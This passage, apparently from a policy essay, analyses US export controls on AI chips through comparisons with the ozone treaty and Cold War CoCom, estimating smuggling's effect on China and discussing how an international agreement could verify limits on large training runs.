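Malaysia, Singapore and other transit countries differ because the United States is willing to sell them chips. It could offer them easier access in return for enforcement. The November rule already exempts American-owned buyers in five countries from its new licence requirement. BIS could extend the exemption to local companies in any country that required licences to import and export AI chips, inspected data centres and shared its records.

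The exemption would need a limit that shrank when smugglers diverted chips. Suppose Malaysia could import 100,000 chips a year without American licences, and smugglers diverted 1,000 of them. If investigators found 250 of the diverted chips and BIS cut the limit by one for each, Malaysia would lose only 250. BIS would have to deduct four chips for every one found to match the 1,000 diverted. But a government that lost chips by reporting smuggling would soon stop reporting it, so BIS should deduct only for cases that the government had missed or concealed.

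Funding could also help, and not much would be needed. The Multilateral Fund paid for ozone offices in developing countries, including the staff who now answer questions about planned shipments. A hundred chip inspectors at $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about the price of three B300 servers in Shenzhen in November.

Giving countries extra time to introduce controls is riskier, because smugglers exploited the ozone treaty's later deadlines for poorer countries. If the United States gave some transit countries longer, chip smugglers would presumably move there.

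The common interest is the weakest part of the bargain. Malaysia has little reason of its own to keep servers out of China, its largest trading partner. A 2021 Chinese law also lets companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory. Malaysia's permit rule already applies to every destination, which can lower this risk. Even so, Washington would be asking Malaysia to take sides, which countries never had to do under the ozone treaty.

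### The Cold War comparison

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, may be a better precedent for the politics of chip controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used this informal body to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Like China today, the Soviet Union had no say in the rules. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare the two efforts in *Hard Then, Harder Now* and expect the current one to run into the same three problems.

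The list of controlled goods tends to grow. In the 1970s American officials sought to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they pressed allies to restrict ordinary personal computers. US controls on China have also spread, from fast processors in 2022 to high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and rented computing in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule on renting also covers foreign-made equipment that contains an American chip, however small a part of the equipment the chip is. The list can also shrink, as it did when Washington eased controls on the H200. But Lind and Mastanduno warn that Washington weakens its argument that controls are needed for security when it trades them away, as it reportedly did in 2025 by allowing sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in exchange for Chinese minerals.

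A longer list of controlled goods is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to defect. CoCom's members requested thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s. In the best-known breach, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned Soviet buyers down until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

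Washington's attempts to discipline its allies made matters worse. When it extended sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the companies to ignore them. The Soviet bloc then accounted for at most 10 per cent of these countries' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. China objects to long-arm jurisdiction but also uses it, and has warned South Korean companies not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese rare earths.

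Most importantly, the Soviet Union still got much of the technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno think Soviet inefficiency held the country back more than CoCom did. Soviet managers once made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify how many hands to use and how many turns to make. Chinese companies are far better at using what they obtain. The chipmaker SMIC has produced advanced chips without the most advanced chipmaking machines.

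This history is a better guide to controls on chipmaking machines than to controls on AI chips. A few milling machines could improve the propellers of a whole submarine fleet, and engineers who learn a manufacturing method can use it repeatedly. But each smuggled H100 adds only one chip's computing power, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. American companies also design most AI chips, so the United States depends less on allies to block the first sale.

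Lind and Mastanduno also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model rivalled American ones in January 2025, as a sign that controls may even speed up Chinese innovation. But DeepSeek trained R1's base model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rule, so its success is better evidence of a badly drawn rule than of what happens when China can't get the chips. Their broader point about leaks is harder to dismiss, because smuggled chips may make up a third of China's AI computing power.

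### Is it enough to slow China down?

Supporters can reply that the controls only need to delay China and raise its costs. Lind and Mastanduno concede part of this. They quote the historian Chris Miller, who says that even the best controls can only throw "sand in the gears", and cite a 1978 estimate that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the estimate came from the official who directed the Pentagon's export controls and had an obvious interest in a favourable answer. Nor can anyone separate the effect of CoCom from that of the Soviet economy.

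A rough calculation suggests how much time chip enforcement could gain. If smuggled chips are a third of China's AI computing power and the total doubles every year, then stopping all smuggling would have put China back by:

log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 years, or about seven months

The delay would be shorter if buyers replaced some of the lost chips with Huawei's, or if China's total were growing faster.

High prices also limit what Chinese developers can do. At five times the American price, a fixed budget buys a fifth as many servers. Better methods can eventually make up for that. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer with a fifth of a rival's computing power could therefore match what the rival can do today in about 18 months at the slowest rate, or five months at the fastest. The rival would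 also have improved by then, so the gap could last as long as the difference in computing power did.

Whether such a gap is enough depends on the purpose of the controls. If the United States wants to stay ahead during a few critical years, even seven months may matter a great deal. But a delay won't deny China's armed forces useful AI altogether, if that is the goal. As Lind and Mastanduno point out, the Soviet Union was behind in technology for decades and was still dangerous.

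The lead also depends on keeping finished models secure. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a small cluster can run it afterwards. Someone who stole the model would not need to smuggle in enough chips to train one.

### If China agreed to limits

The comparison would change if the United States, China and other countries agreed to limit or monitor the largest AI training runs. The US and China are discussing AI, but not yet limits or monitoring of this kind. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said they had also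 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of this limits computing power. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over chips also remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

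The most detailed proposals come from researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI development. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Companies could keep running existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes caps on chip production and a global registry that tracks each chip through the supply chain.

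*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to find and several small sites can share one training run. Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Most of the other methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that better access for inspectors could often replace them.

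Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Under "compute accounting", a data centre would log its work, and inspectors would verify enough of the log to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. They might repeat some of the logged work on computers that both sides trusted.

The standard of proof would be high. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible first threshold for closer scrutiny. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours.

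| H100s working together | Time to reach 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days |
| 5,000 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 6 days |

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for 92 per cent of them to rule out a single such run. For a country with a million chips, the figure would be 99.9 per cent. Small errors would matter as much as they did in estimates of CFC smuggling. A higher threshold would make the task easier but allow larger training runs.

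An agreement would make several ozone-era tools more useful. Chinese customs officers would have a duty to stop undeclared chips, and paired licences could cover a shipment all the way to the buyer. Members could also refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, and an outsider could then end the restriction by joining. The threat would work best while a few companies made nearly all the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that today's export controls help by reducing the number of governments that have to take part. However, the same controls are pushing China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken any later threat to cut off its supply.

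Governments would also be more tempted to cheat. The CFC smugglers of the 1990s were mostly private traders deceiving their own or foreign governments. A state that broke an AI agreement could use its intelligence services to hide chips, and it would control the customs records meant to expose them. Because there is no equivalent of atmospheric CFC measurements for checking countries' reports on chips, an AI agreement would need foreign inspectors from the start.

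### Exemptions and old stocks

Exemptions caused trouble throughout the ozone treaty's history. Traders passed off new CFCs as recycled, and sent CFCs meant for developing countries to rich ones. Exemptions can also lead to emissions when nobody abuses them. The treaty does not limit CFCs that factories use up in making other chemicals, and in 2023 scientists reported that emissions of five little-used CFCs had risen over the previous decade, probably in part because they escaped during the production of HFCs.

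An AI agreement is most likely to exempt military data centres, since Barnett expects that governments may refuse to let inspectors in. It might also exempt smaller civilian sites. If the limit were 1,000 chips, a developer could link ten sites with 999 chips each and, with good enough connections, finish a run of 10²⁵ calculations in about a month. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule deals with a similar problem by adding together data centres that are networked to work as one. An agreement could do the same, though inspectors would first have to discover the link.

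The ozone treaty's trade licences cover recycled gas as well as new gas. The equivalent for chips would be registering every chip, including exempt ones. A government could declare how many chips it had sent to military sites and still keep its military work secret. Inspectors could compare that number with factory and import records, but they could not check that the chips were still at those sites.

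Chips made before an agreement would be harder to deal with, as old stocks of CFC-12 were after the US ban. Many AI chips already in use would have no reliable record of ownership, especially smuggled ones. One per cent of the chips thought to have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁵ calculations in about six weeks. An amnesty that let owners keep the smuggled chips they declared might bring some of them into the registry, but the United States would have to accept that the smuggling had succeeded.

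Negotiations could set off a rush to buy. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Chinese companies stockpiled chips and chipmaking machines after Washington announced its controls but before its allies followed, and Barnett fears that governments would do the same before a limit on AI took effect. The ozone treaty guarded against this in rich countries but not in developing ones. It measured rich countries' cuts against 1986, the year before they signed, so they could not raise their limits by making more. For developing countries it used the average for 1995–97, which gave them years to increase their consumption first. China's CFC output had soared by then, though growing demand for refrigerators was surely a large part of the reason. An agreement that based each country's allowance on the chips it already had should therefore use a date before the talks began.
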